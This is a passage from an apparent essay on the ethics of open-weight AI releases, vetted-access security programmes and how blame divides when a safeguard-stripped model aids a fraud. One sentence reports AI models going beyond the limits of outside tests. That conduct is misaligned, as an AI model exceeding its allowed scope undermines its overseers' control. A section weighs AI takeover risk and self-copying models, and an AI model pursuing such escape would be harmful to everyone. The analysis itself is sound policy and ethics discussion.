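Security professionals have stronger evidence that safeguards interfere with their work. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's security team first tried a leading American model, but its safeguards hindered the investigation because the model couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 logs of the intruder's actions. "Open models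 let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," said Clement Delangue, the company's chief executive.

Delangue's business depends on open models, but other evidence supports the complaint and shows that fewer refusals have a real benefit. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may affect people doing legitimate security work, and OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes the same problem among people who defend networks or test them by attacking them.

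The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for stripped models than it may seem, because nothing in the reports suggests that anyone had stripped GLM 5.2. The case shows the value of a capable model that a company can run privately, but a narrower release might have been enough. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme for vetted users within days. If the company had belonged to the programme before the attack, its team might not have needed another model. However, an organisation can't easily apply for access during an emergency, so vetting helps most when done in advance.

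Security work also differs from fiction in who benefits. A team that repairs a bank's software protects the bank's customers, who are among the people criminals would target with the same model. This makes the benefit easier to weigh against the risk, but it still matters whether security teams could get the model without attackers getting it too.

### Safety research

To learn how dangerous a model is, researchers have to see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in AI training data, told 404 Media that open datasets and the models trained on them may be bad, but at least outsiders can find out how they work. Being able to study a model this way is also a real benefit, and it reaches the public if the research leads to better safeguards.

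Safety research rarely requires the public release of a model without safeguards. If a model's weights are already public, a competent research team can alter its own copy. Otherwise, the developer can give outside testers a special version. OpenAI (2026) says some outside security tests deliberately use models with lowered safeguards to measure what the models can do. The company has also given government institutes in the United States and Britain access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, to test its abilities and safeguards.

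Such arrangements have their own risks. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of the test. These arrangements also let the company choose who examines its product, and it may prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. This is a good reason for independent bodies to decide who gets access, but it does little to justify giving the same model to people who do no research.

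### Programmes for vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI now run the largest programmes of this kind. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that safeguards on the company's publicly available models "block most cyber work" because defenders and attackers use the same skills. Vetted users get versions that block less.

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, describes three levels of access. The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malicious software. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for it. The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on a client's systems, and only organisations can apply. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group authorised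 to test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic vets its members with the US government.

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic's partners in an earlier version of the programme identified at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. The figure comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in reporting a large number, and it counts vulnerabilities found rather than repaired. Anthropic (2026) concedes that the work has not yet reduced the risk enough. Still, the programme makes it hard to argue that defenders benefit only if everyone gets the model.

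OpenAI's figures show how much the level of access matters. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the company's programme has had two tiers since August. Members of the lower one, Daybreak Blue, use GPT-5.6 Sol without the security filters around it, while members of the higher one, Daybreak Red, get a separate model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. In tests with requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login, the models responded as follows:

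| Version | Share of advanced requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, presumably because the model's trained refusals remained. Someone who qualifies only for Daybreak Blue is therefore nearly as restricted in this kind of work as a member of the public. The test provides little evidence about routine defence, such as reviewing code, which may go much better.

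### What narrower access costs those outside it

Vetting places some burden on everyone who goes through it. The French trade article *Cybersécurité et IA* (LeMagIT, 2026) says that specialists in Anthropic's programme accept closer monitoring in return for models without filters. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that individual members of OpenAI's programme had to secure their accounts with a physical device by 1 September or go back to ordinary access. These demands are reasonable for people who handle something dangerous.

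People who don't qualify lose more. A self-taught researcher with no employer and no record of reported flaws doesn't fit easily into any of Anthropic's tiers, however honest and skilled she is. She also can't build a record as quickly as rivals who already have the better tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an earlier model, which an established company can do more easily than a small one.

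Nationality can also affect who gets access. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI could at first offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default. By September companies were competing to become "trusted partners" with early access to new models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that the scheme baffled people outside the administration. That confusion makes the scheme a poor way to decide who may use the models to defend themselves.

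Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that restricting honest defenders while attackers have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". This is a serious objection to current vetting. But a public release would also strengthen the attackers, so the better first response is to give more defenders access, as the analyst Shrenik Kothari recommends in the same report. Companies can also help defenders without giving them the model. Anthropic, for example, now offers free security scans to open-source projects and gives their maintainers a list of flaws and suggested repairs.

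### Tiered release of weights

A company that hosts its model can give the public one version and specialists another. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but give only a limited group its full hacking ability. This is harder to do with open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model in stages as they show each stage is safe, and withhold it where there is a credible threat of misuse. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 roughly followed this pattern.

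Staging lets a developer stop before the last step, but can't undo that step. The developer also can't rely on the licence to keep criminals away. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military use although their licence forbade it. Even a small group of trusted recipients may leak the weights. In January 2024 an employee of an early-access customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models online. Access through the developer's own servers is safer in this respect, because a vetted user who turns out to be dishonest has no weights to leak.

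An individual modifier can't set up a vetting programme with the US government. But he can send a stripped model only to researchers whose work he knows, or to people who explain why they need it. He would then reach fewer people, and some honest strangers would lose a convenience. If his purpose was research, he should be able to accept both.

### Resistance to concentrated power

People who fear concentrated power can object that this reasoning assumes what they dispute. They see a vetting programme run by Anthropic or the White House as part of the problem, so they think no narrower release of that kind could achieve what they want. They are right that the test must allow for this. Events in 2026 also support their fear, since a government decided within a few weeks who could use the strongest models.

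The strongest objection to the argument from power is that it may not require removing the safeguards for everyone. An open-weight model that still refuses to help with fraud and poisoning already gives its users considerable independence, because nobody can read their questions or cut them off. If the model also refuses to criticise a government, a modifier has a strong justification for removing that refusal, since this makes users freer. It is much less clear how a model that writes phishing emails protects anyone from tyranny. The argument from power is therefore a good argument for open weights and for removing political censorship, but a poor one for removing every safeguard.

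It does have an advantage over the argument from fiction, because the benefit, if real, goes to nearly everyone. An argument about an even larger danger has the same advantage.

### An argument that accepts 100,000 deaths a year

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* It concerns open-weight models that could give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but he still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harms.

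The estimate compares two worlds. In one, developers publish such models. In the other nobody does, and the closed models of similar ability have good safeguards. Greenblatt puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million, and thinks that open weights would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic of that kind by somewhat more than 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be:

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

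Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt does stress that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the danger, and that one notorious attack might inspire others. The toll would be far below the average in most years but could be in the millions in a few. He calls the figure very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many fairly competent people want to attempt such an attack.

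He doesn't think ordinary benefits could justify this. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same model in closed form, and he doubts that they would.

Greenblatt thinks open release is justified because it reduces a larger danger. He puts the chance that AI systems will seize control from humanity at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average across the possible outcomes. He believes open weights help because researchers outside the companies can study and alter the models, and because the public sees sooner what AI can do. About eight billion people are alive, so 100,000 deaths are one in 80,000. If a year of open release lowered the chance that everyone dies by more than that, it would prevent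 more deaths on average than it caused.

The argument is forceful because such a small reduction would be enough, but the small size also makes it fragile. Nobody can measure an effect of one in 80,000 on the chance of an AI takeover, or even be sure whether it is an increase or a decrease. Greenblatt accepts that open weights could also increase the danger by helping outsiders build more capable systems. If that effect is slightly larger than the benefit to research, the release makes a takeover more likely, which adds to the deaths it causes in other ways.

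One commenter on the post found little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, and so doubted the benefit. Researchers mostly used smaller models, so developers could provide much of the benefit by publishing models that were not yet dangerous. Someone replied that researchers did use some fairly large models and would probably use larger ones in future. Greenblatt also says that the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave outside safety researchers better access. A narrower release would then achieve much of the purpose, and the argument for accepting the deaths would be much weaker.

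Greenblatt's conclusion is more cautious than his figures might suggest. He describes such releases as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and says he won't campaign for them, though he advises people worried about an AI takeover not to campaign against them. He wants developers to remove dangerous virology from the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by a half or two-thirds, and to press for better checks on orders of synthetic DNA. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. His conclusion therefore can't justify a release today unless somebody has checked that the model can do neither.

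People who remove safeguards from a released model can use even less of the argument. It is about publishing weights, and once the original weights are public, outside researchers already have most of what they need. A copy without safeguards saves some work for researchers and terrorists alike.

### Whether someone who won't add up lives could accept it

Many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, and would still think so if the numbers were larger. They need not reject Greenblatt's argument for that reason, because the person killed gets nothing in return, whereas nearly everyone alive faces both the danger of a pandemic and the danger of an AI takeover. On Greenblatt's figures, a year of open releases gives the average person an extra one in 80,000 chance of dying. If the releases lower that person's chance of dying in a takeover by more, they are in that person's interest.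 A developer could then justify them to each person separately, without using one person's gain to offset another's loss.

This version of the argument requires more than Greenblatt's. Each person has to gain, not just the average person. A woman of 85 is in great danger from a new virus and may not live long enough to benefit from a safer future, so the release may leave her worse off. The benefit also has to be fairly well established. A surgeon can't justify a risky operation by saying that it might help and might equally make things worse, and we know little more than that about how open weights affect the chance of a takeover.

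Some people will object to the release even if it improves everyone's chances. They may judge it by what happens to particular people, not by everyone's chances beforehand. The parents of a child who dies in an attack will not be satisfied to hear that her odds were good. Others may hold that doing harm needs much stronger reasons than allowing it. On this view, a small improvement in everyone's chances is not enough to justify publishing the model, because publishing it helps to arm the attackers, while holding it back only fails to prevent a takeover that others would cause.

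Consent could change their answer, since people may accept risks for themselves that others may not impose on them. Greenblatt comes close to this when he says that a company publishing such a model would be "a unilateral and aggressive action", at least unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed and representative assembly of citizens, had made the decision. An assembly can't obtain everyone's agreement, and people in other countries might ask why it should speak for them. But it would give those at risk some say in the decision, which they don't have when a company or a lone modifier decides.

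## Dividing responsibility and deciding what is owed afterwards

Several parties often handle a model before someone uses it to commit a crime. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and publishes the weights. A modifier removes the refusals and advertises a model that "answers anything". A redistributor compresses it to run on a laptop, and a hosting site stores the compressed copy. A programmer builds a letter-writing app around it. A customer then uses the app to pose as a bank and takes £60,000 from a retired teacher.

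The customer's free choice to steal doesn't clear the other five of responsibility, but they did very different things. Anyone judging them has to decide how responsible each one is and what each owes the teacher now that the money is gone.

### What each party controlled and knew

The company made the earliest and largest choices when it selected the training data, ran the tests and decided to publish. It couldn't know who would remove the model's safeguards, but it could be almost certain that somebody would. It had almost no control over the model after publication, but before then it could have measured what the model would do without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or decided to keep the weights private.

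The modifier chose which refusals to remove and who could have the result. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that people who alter another developer's model may know little about how it was made, and so may struggle to recognise risks. This is a fair excuse for someone who weakens a model's safeguards by accident, but this modifier removed them on purpose, knew what was missing, and could have kept the refusals about fraud.

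The redistributor controlled only the compressed copy. A few accounts produce most repackaged models, so some of them may convert files in bulk without reading the descriptions. But the redistributor could have read the words "answers anything" in this model's description and left the model out.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website system Drupal and supports open weights, writes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that a hosting site controls what it tells visitors about a model's origin, which security checks it runs and how it limits access. A large site can't examine every upload by hand, but it can read complaints. If a bank's fraud team had reported this model a month earlier and nobody at the site had opened the message, the site would bear some responsibility for the harm that followed.

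The app's builder decided what the product would and wouldn't do. Buytaert stresses that a model only generates output, while the people who build a product around it decide what data it can reach and which actions need a person's approval. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) note that approval steps in AI hacking tools protect honest users from accidents but don't stop a criminal, who will approve the attack. The builder would have done better to block letters written in a bank's name. Suppose an earlier customer had complained that the app wrote convincing bank letters, and the builder did nothing because sales were good.

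The fraudster decided whether the crime happened at all. He knew everything that made it wrong and could have closed the app.

### Why blame doesn't come in shares

One way to divide responsibility is to treat it as a fixed total, like a restaurant bill. If the six share it equally, each answers for £10,000 of the teacher's loss. The shares could be unequal, with half going to the fraudster, but they must still add up to the whole. Each person's share therefore shrinks when someone else joins in. If the fraudster recruits four friends to make phone calls, ten people divide the loss, and the modifier's share falls from £10,000 to £6,000, even though the modifier did the same thing and the teacher lost the same amount.

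In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against this way of counting with a choice between two rescues. A hundred miners will drown unless four people stand on a platform so that their weight raises a lift. Four others are ready to do it. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. If the five of you share the credit equally, you each save twenty miners, which is more than ten, so on this view you should join. But the four would have saved all the miners without you, so joining them saves no one and leaves the ten to die.

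In the other rescue, only four people can reach the platform, and you are one of them. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the hundred miners is twenty-five, so if you count in shares, you will leave to save the fifty, and the miners will drown. Parfit concludes that you should ask what would happen if you acted differently. By that test, you save all hundred miners, and so does each of the other three. This is consistent because each of you saves them with the help of the others.

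The app's builder could make the same mistake. Suppose the fraudster would have given up without the app, and closing it would have cost the builder £15,000 in sales. A builder who counts only an equal share of the harm will compare £15,000 with £10,000 and keep selling, even though closing the app would have saved the teacher all £60,000.

Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total for the contributors to divide, because the teacher lost a definite sum that should be repaid only once. People who reason about blame in shares may be confusing the two.

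### When no single contributor made a difference

Parfit's test helps less with the modifier. Suppose no rival company's open model wrote well enough for the app, but other modifiers had published similar stripped copies, other redistributors had compressed them and other sites hosted them. If this modifier had published nothing, the fraud would have gone ahead with another copy. The same is true of the redistributor and the hosting site.

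Parfit describes a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to say that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The two shots together harmed the man, because he would have lived if neither person had fired.

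Parfit counts only the smallest group of people who could have spared the man by all acting differently. Without this limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the death, because the man would also have lived if both gunmen and Astaire had acted differently.

This rule suits gunmen who act side by side, but it works badly for people who act one after another. The teacher would have kept her money if the fraudster alone had acted differently, so he forms a smallest group by himself. The same is true of the builder and of the company. The modifiers belong to none of these groups. Parfit noticed a related difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform that needs only four, and he accepted that his rule needed a further claim.

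One repair is to consider each stage of the chain separately. If every modifier who published a comparable copy had held back, the app's builder would have had only models that refuse. So the modifiers together made the fraud possible, and the one whose copy the builder used can't escape responsibility by pointing out that others published similar copies. Modifiers whose copies weren't used in this fraud took a similar risk, but on Gardner's view of complicity they didn't contribute to the fraud.

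### Full responsibility or degrees of complicity

A second approach holds every contributor responsible for the whole loss, which is possible if, as Zimmerman and Blomberg argue, blame is not a fixed amount. But unless the approach allows for excuses, a redistributor who never read a description would be blamed as much as a builder who ignored a complaint. Blomberg avoids this result by calling people fully blameworthy only if they have no excuse. Full responsibility is therefore best understood as a starting point, and each contributor may then argue that they deserve less blame.

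A third approach is to judge each person by the kind and degree of their complicity. This means distinguishing the person who commits the wrong from those who help, then considering how much the help mattered, what each helper knew and wanted, and how easily they could have refrained from helping. These judgments don't have to sum to a fixed total of responsibility.

In the teacher's case, equal shares would give everyone £10,000 to answer for, and full responsibility would give everyone £60,000. Neither distinguishes between the six. The table compares what each could have prevented alone with the blame each deserves for their part:

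| Contributor | Loss this party alone could have prevented | Blame by kind and degree |
|---|---|---|
| Company | £60,000 | A helper; anything from none to serious, depending on its tests and reasons |
| Modifier | None | A helper; serious, for recklessly removing refusals about fraud |
| Redistributor | None | A helper; mild, for not looking |
| Hosting site | None | A helper; moderate, for leaving a report unread |
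| App builder | £60,000 | A helper; heavy, for ignoring a known misuse in order to profit |
| Fraudster | £60,000 | The wrongdoer; heaviest |

The two columns differ for the company and the modifier. The company may deserve no blame, even though it could have prevented the whole loss. The modifier deserves a good deal of blame but could not have prevented any of the loss.

Judging blame by degree is less precise than dividing it by six. Two careful people could disagree about whether the modifier or the hosting site behaved worse, and neither could say how many times worse the builder was. But judging by degree gives sensible results when the facts change. If the modifier had kept the refusals about fraud and the builder had found a way around them, the modifier's blame would drop to almost nothing. The builder's blame might rise because of the extra effort, but not necessarily by as much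 as the modifier's fell.

### Stripping that the developer could foresee

A company that knows people routinely remove the safety training from popular models can't treat its licence as a safeguard. The company can say that it trained the model to refuse fraud and that the licence forbade anyone to undo the training. Williams and colleagues confirm that developers' terms typically prohibit this. But a breach of the licence only gives the company a complaint against the modifier, and does nothing for the teacher.

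How much the company could foresee depends on what the modifier did. Removing refusals exposes abilities that the company gave the model and could have measured. New abilities that the modifier adds are harder to foresee. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap ways to improve a finished model, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. If a modifier trained the chatbot on a private collection of virology papers, the company could hardly have tested for that change, so the modifier would answer for most of the extra danger. The company should still leave a margin by asking whether the release would be safe if the model turned out somewhat more capable than its tests suggest.

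The company is therefore at fault if it published a model that would be too dangerous once its safeguards were removed. If it tested the model without refusals, found that the model would add little to what fraudsters could already do, and had good reasons to publish, it contributed to the theft but does not deserve blame. If it tested only the version that refuses, it was at least negligent.

### Control and due care

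Buytaert would assign responsibility to whoever controlled the relevant choice. His own project, Drupal, is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws, because it controls that, but it isn't responsible for a fraudulent website merely because the site uses its code. He wants governments to regulate AI much as they regulate road traffic, with separate rules for each party. Carmakers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The rule about bars fits the app's builder well, since the builder kept providing the service after a clear sign of trouble.

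People can give control away, which creates a problem for this principle. If only those who had control when the harm occurred were responsible, a company could avoid responsibility by publishing its model's weights, while a company that kept its model on its own servers would be responsible for every misuse. Buytaert prevents this result by treating the release as a choice the developer controls. The principle then identifies whose choices to examine, but not how careful those people should have been.

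*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that people have tacitly assumed that open-source developers are immune from liability, and traces this assumption to a discredited theory that charities should not have to answer for the harm they do. The reasons for requiring due care remain even if giving a model away is generous and useful. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated software with donated food and blood. Under the common law, giving food away instead of selling it did not change the supplier's liability. Legislatures later gave donors partial protection.

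In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that open models should be held to the same legal and ethical standards as closed ones. He was formerly an in-house lawyer at Ai2, a non-profit laboratory that publishes open models. He would exempt genuine research by non-profit academic institutions, but only if they restrict access to verified researchers. Someone who uploads a model without safeguards for anyone to download would not qualify.

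Atkinson's case is strongest on copyright and privacy, where an unlawful copy stays unlawful even if the copier gives it away. Safety is more complicated because the same standard of care can require different precautions. A company that hosts its model can add a filter after the first complaint, but one that publishes the weights can't, so it may have to do more before release to be equally careful.

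Buytaert, Choi and Atkinson disagree less than their titles suggest. Buytaert would let developers publish by default but expects them to test first. He would let a government block a release only if the model made mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous. Fraud doesn't meet his threshold, so he wouldn't have blocked the model the thief used. But a government can have good reasons to permit a careless release, and the teacher can still blame whoever was careless.

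### Proposals for regulating modifiers

Williams and colleagues consider what governments should do about people who alter other developers' models. Governments could regulate these people directly, make the original developers guard against alterations, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law. The article recommends issuing guidance now and requiring original developers to consider likely alterations when they assess risk. Under this proposal, governments would regulate the people who alter models only if harm from altered models continued despite these measures.

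Those who modify a model would have duties only if the original was already regulated and they either knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had other reason to believe their changes could create an unacceptable risk. They would have to register with an authority, then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it, perhaps by confining the model to a restricted setting.

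This test would cover the modifier in the teacher's case if the company's model was regulated. It might not cover the redistributor, who altered no safeguards, and it doesn't apply to hosting sites, which the article leaves to later research. It would also be hard to enforce against someone who uploads under a false name. Hosting sites could help by asking for proof of registration before accepting a version of a regulated model with its safeguards removed.

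Williams and colleagues are cautious because most people who modify models do useful work, and a small firm may be unable to afford the paperwork. In 2025 they found verifiable cases of harm by modifiers "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to trace harm to a particular modification. They also concede that many duties they suggest for original developers, such as monitoring what others do with a model, would be impractical when the weights are public.

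### The poisoner's duty to warn

Someone who has released a model's weights is in a position somewhat like that of the poisoner in Hanna's example, who has a duty to warn the person about to drink from the teapot. That duty seems stronger than a duty to rescue strangers but weaker than the duty not to kill, and it is hard to explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingmar Persson suspects that people who put their own victims first are mainly trying to avoid guilt, which he calls "repulsive moral self-indulgence". If what matters is that someone will suffer a wrong, the poisoner should care as much about other people's victims as about their own.

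Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* offers a better explanation. The poisoner has already wronged the drinker by putting him in danger, and people have special obligations to those they have wronged. These obligations seem to have the right strength. On this account, the poisoner is concerned with what she owes the drinker rather than with her own moral record.

Unruh extends the duty to people who did nothing blameworthy. Suppose the poisoner used arsenic because one of the victims had labelled the jar as sugar. As soon as she learns of the mistake, she should go back to warn them. A redistributor who had no reason to suspect a model, or a developer whose careful safeguards failed, is in a similar position on learning that people are getting hurt, and should also act.

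People can have a special reason to help those they may have harmed. Unruh thinks that a woman who is 75% sure she poisoned people with arsenic may at least prioritize helping her possible victims over helping five strangers who have certainly swallowed it. A modifier who reads that fraudsters are probably using their model therefore shouldn't wait for proof that the copy was theirs before acting.

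### Withdrawal, warning, help and compensation

Unlike the poisoner in the teapot comparison, who knows who will drink the tea and can pour it away, someone who modifies a model doesn't know who the victims are or where all the copies are. But the modifier can still do several useful things.

Withdrawing the model is the easiest remedy. The modifier can take the page down, ask redistributors to remove their copies and stop work on the next version. This won't stop a fraudster who already has the file, but it may keep others from downloading it. It also takes very little effort, so even a small benefit is reason enough to do it. The hosting site can do more, because it can also remove copies uploaded by other people.

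Buytaert explains that when someone privately reports a security flaw in Drupal, its security team keeps the report private while it prepares a repair, then tells site owners to upgrade. This works because site owners want the repair. Fraudsters don't want their model to start refusing again, and a public announcement that it writes convincing fake bank letters would advertise it. The modifier should first tell people who can protect others, such as banks, the hosting site and the builders of apps that use the model. If honest users are at risk, perhaps because the model gives dangerous medical advice, the modifier should warn the public.

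Releasers can also help investigators. The app's builder may have records that identify the thief or reveal other victims, and the modifier may be able to help a bank recognise the model's style. Releasers know things about the model that outsiders would take weeks to discover.

The fraudster owes the teacher the full £60,000. If the police never find him, it would be unfair to leave her with the whole loss when others helped cause it. The builder knew about the misuse and profited from it, so the builder should pay first, followed by the modifier and the hosting site according to their fault. If the modifier works alone and has no money while the company is rich, that is a reason to ask the company for help, but it doesn't make the company more to blame.

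Often nobody will be able to connect a loss to a particular model. Williams and colleagues note that victims would struggle to prove in court that a developer's carelessness harmed them, because developers know much more about their models than victims do. A releaser who knows that a model has probably hurt people, but can't identify them, could contribute to a fund for fraud victims or to work on preventing fraud. Anyone who made money from the harmful uses should at least give up that money.

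Some of the necessary work requires contributors to act together. If one site removes a model, copies may survive on others, so the sites need a way to tell each other about dangerous uploads. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) draws on two philosophers. Karl-Otto Apel held that people share a responsibility to notice common problems and to make sure that someone has the job of solving them. Iris Marion Young argued that if responsibility means only individual liability, people can excuse themselves by pleading ignorance, blaming their employer or pointing out how little they could do alone. People can act on a shared responsibility without first proving anyone's guilt. But everyone can also leave a shared task to someone else, so the largest hosting sites should begin, because they are few and can act on many copies at once.

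### Giving up the power to put things right

All these remedies are weaker than switching a model off. A releaser who publishes weights knows this in advance, which may oblige them to take more care before release than a company that can still switch its model off.

Unruh discusses a related case in which a woman expects to have a button that would undo something she has done, but can disable it beforehand. If she ought to undo a wrong decision when she can, it seems equally plausible that she ought not to make undoing it impossible. Unruh also argues that people can owe precautions to those they have not yet wronged. Someone prone to drunk driving should book a taxi before going out, even if it is expensive, because later they may not be able to stop themselves. Publishing weights similarly limits what the releaser can do later, so they have to do beforehand what a hosting company could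 leave until the first complaint.

The risk itself is also larger. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of contributing to a serious harm that would not otherwise have happened. If a company hosts it and withdraws it after three months, the chance of at least one such harm is about 0.3%. If copies circulate for five years, the chance is about 6%, nearly twenty times as high:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^60 ≈ 0.06

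These figures are illustrative, and the monthly risk should fall as people move to newer models. But a small monthly risk matters more when nobody can end it. Parfit makes the same point about nuclear engineers. They shouldn't treat a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will cause a catastrophe as negligible, because with many components in many reactors, a catastrophe would come fairly soon.

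Some people value open weights because nobody can take them back. A hosted model can disappear because a government demands it, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026. Unruh's case allows for this concern, because disabling the button is permissible if pressing it would be wrong. Someone who expects officials to withdraw a model for criticising them has a good reason to put it beyond their reach. The same reasoning hardly applies to a model altered to help with fraud, since the most likely reason for withdrawing it is that it is hurting people.

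Waiting, by contrast, is usually reversible. A developer who is unsure can host the model for six months, see how people misuse it, and then publish the weights. The delay holds up researchers and honest users, and some of them may give up, but the developer can end it at any time.

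## How intuitive blame goes wrong

When people hear that a retired teacher has lost her savings and that a modifier advertised a model that "answers anything", they usually react at once, without working through the causes, risks and reasons behind the release. Philosophers also rely on quick reactions when they test a theory on a case like the enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net. Psychologists have found that such reactions can depend on how someone tells the story, and sometimes on details irrelevant to what a person did.

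### Moving the rock

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested whether ordinary people treat enabling harm as a category of its own. They ran three experiments, each with a new group of 240 American internet users. Each person read one of four short stories in which a cart injures a man named Tom. In these stories, John pushes the cart, removes a rock that would have stopped it, puts a rock in Tom's way as Tom tries to escape, or stands by when he could have blocked the cart. Half the readers were told that John knew about Tom and could easily have acted differently. The other half were told that John didn't know about Tom and couldn't have been expected to.

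In the first experiment, readers chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, readers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John does | Did he know? | "Doing", out of two options | "Enabling", out of three options | Should compensate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Yes | 83% | 13% | 6.2 |
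| Pushes the cart | No | 57% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Removes the rock | Yes | 63% | 37% | 5.9 |
| Removes the rock | No | 20% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Stands by | Yes | 10% | 20% | 4.3 |
| Stands by | No | 7% | 17% | 2.6 |

Barry and colleagues conclude that people distinguish enabling harm from both doing and allowing it. Their evidence supports this well when John is innocent. But when he knew about Tom, the thirty readers of the rock story split almost evenly, with eleven choosing enabling, ten doing and nine allowing. More than half of readers also called an innocent push enabling, although Barry and Øverland's own theory classifies a push as doing harm. Some people may choose the word "enabling" partly to say that John isn't much to blame.

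When John knew about Tom, 63% of readers said that removing the rock was doing harm. Only 20% said so when he didn't know, even though he moved the same rock from the path of the same cart. This result is a reason to watch for circular reasoning about a release. An observer who dislikes a modifier may say that she did harm, then argue that she therefore needs an exceptionally good justification. If a university team the observer likes publishes the same file, the observer may say that the team only "enabled" harm and hold it to an easier test.

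When asked about compensation, readers thought that an innocent John who removed the rock owed Tom no more than an innocent bystander did. People who react this way may also overlook what a blameless developer owes once harm is discovered, such as a prompt warning.

### When disapproval affects the description

Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) had already found a similar tendency in two experiments, reported in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*. When people thought conduct was morally bad, they were more likely to describe it as doing harm rather than allowing harm. Philosophers usually reason in the opposite direction, classifying the conduct first and then asking how hard it is to justify.

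Other evidence suggests that the label may matter less to people's verdicts than philosophers assume. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that an agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. They infer that people don't base their moral judgment on whether they classify the act as a killing. If so, two people may settle whether a modifier "did" or "enabled" a fraud without changing what either thinks of the modifier.

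Disapproval also seems to affect what people call intentional. In the best-known experiment, from *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003), a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman cares only about the profits and goes ahead. In a second version, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent. In the first version, 82% of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally, but in the second only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

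According to *The Knobe Effect*, a review of this research, other experiments have produced the same result with different stories and with people of different cultures and ages. Researchers disagree about the explanation. The everyday idea of an intentional act may be partly moral, or people may say "intentionally" to express blame. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues think their results count against the claim that people decide whether an act was intentional by first judging it morally.

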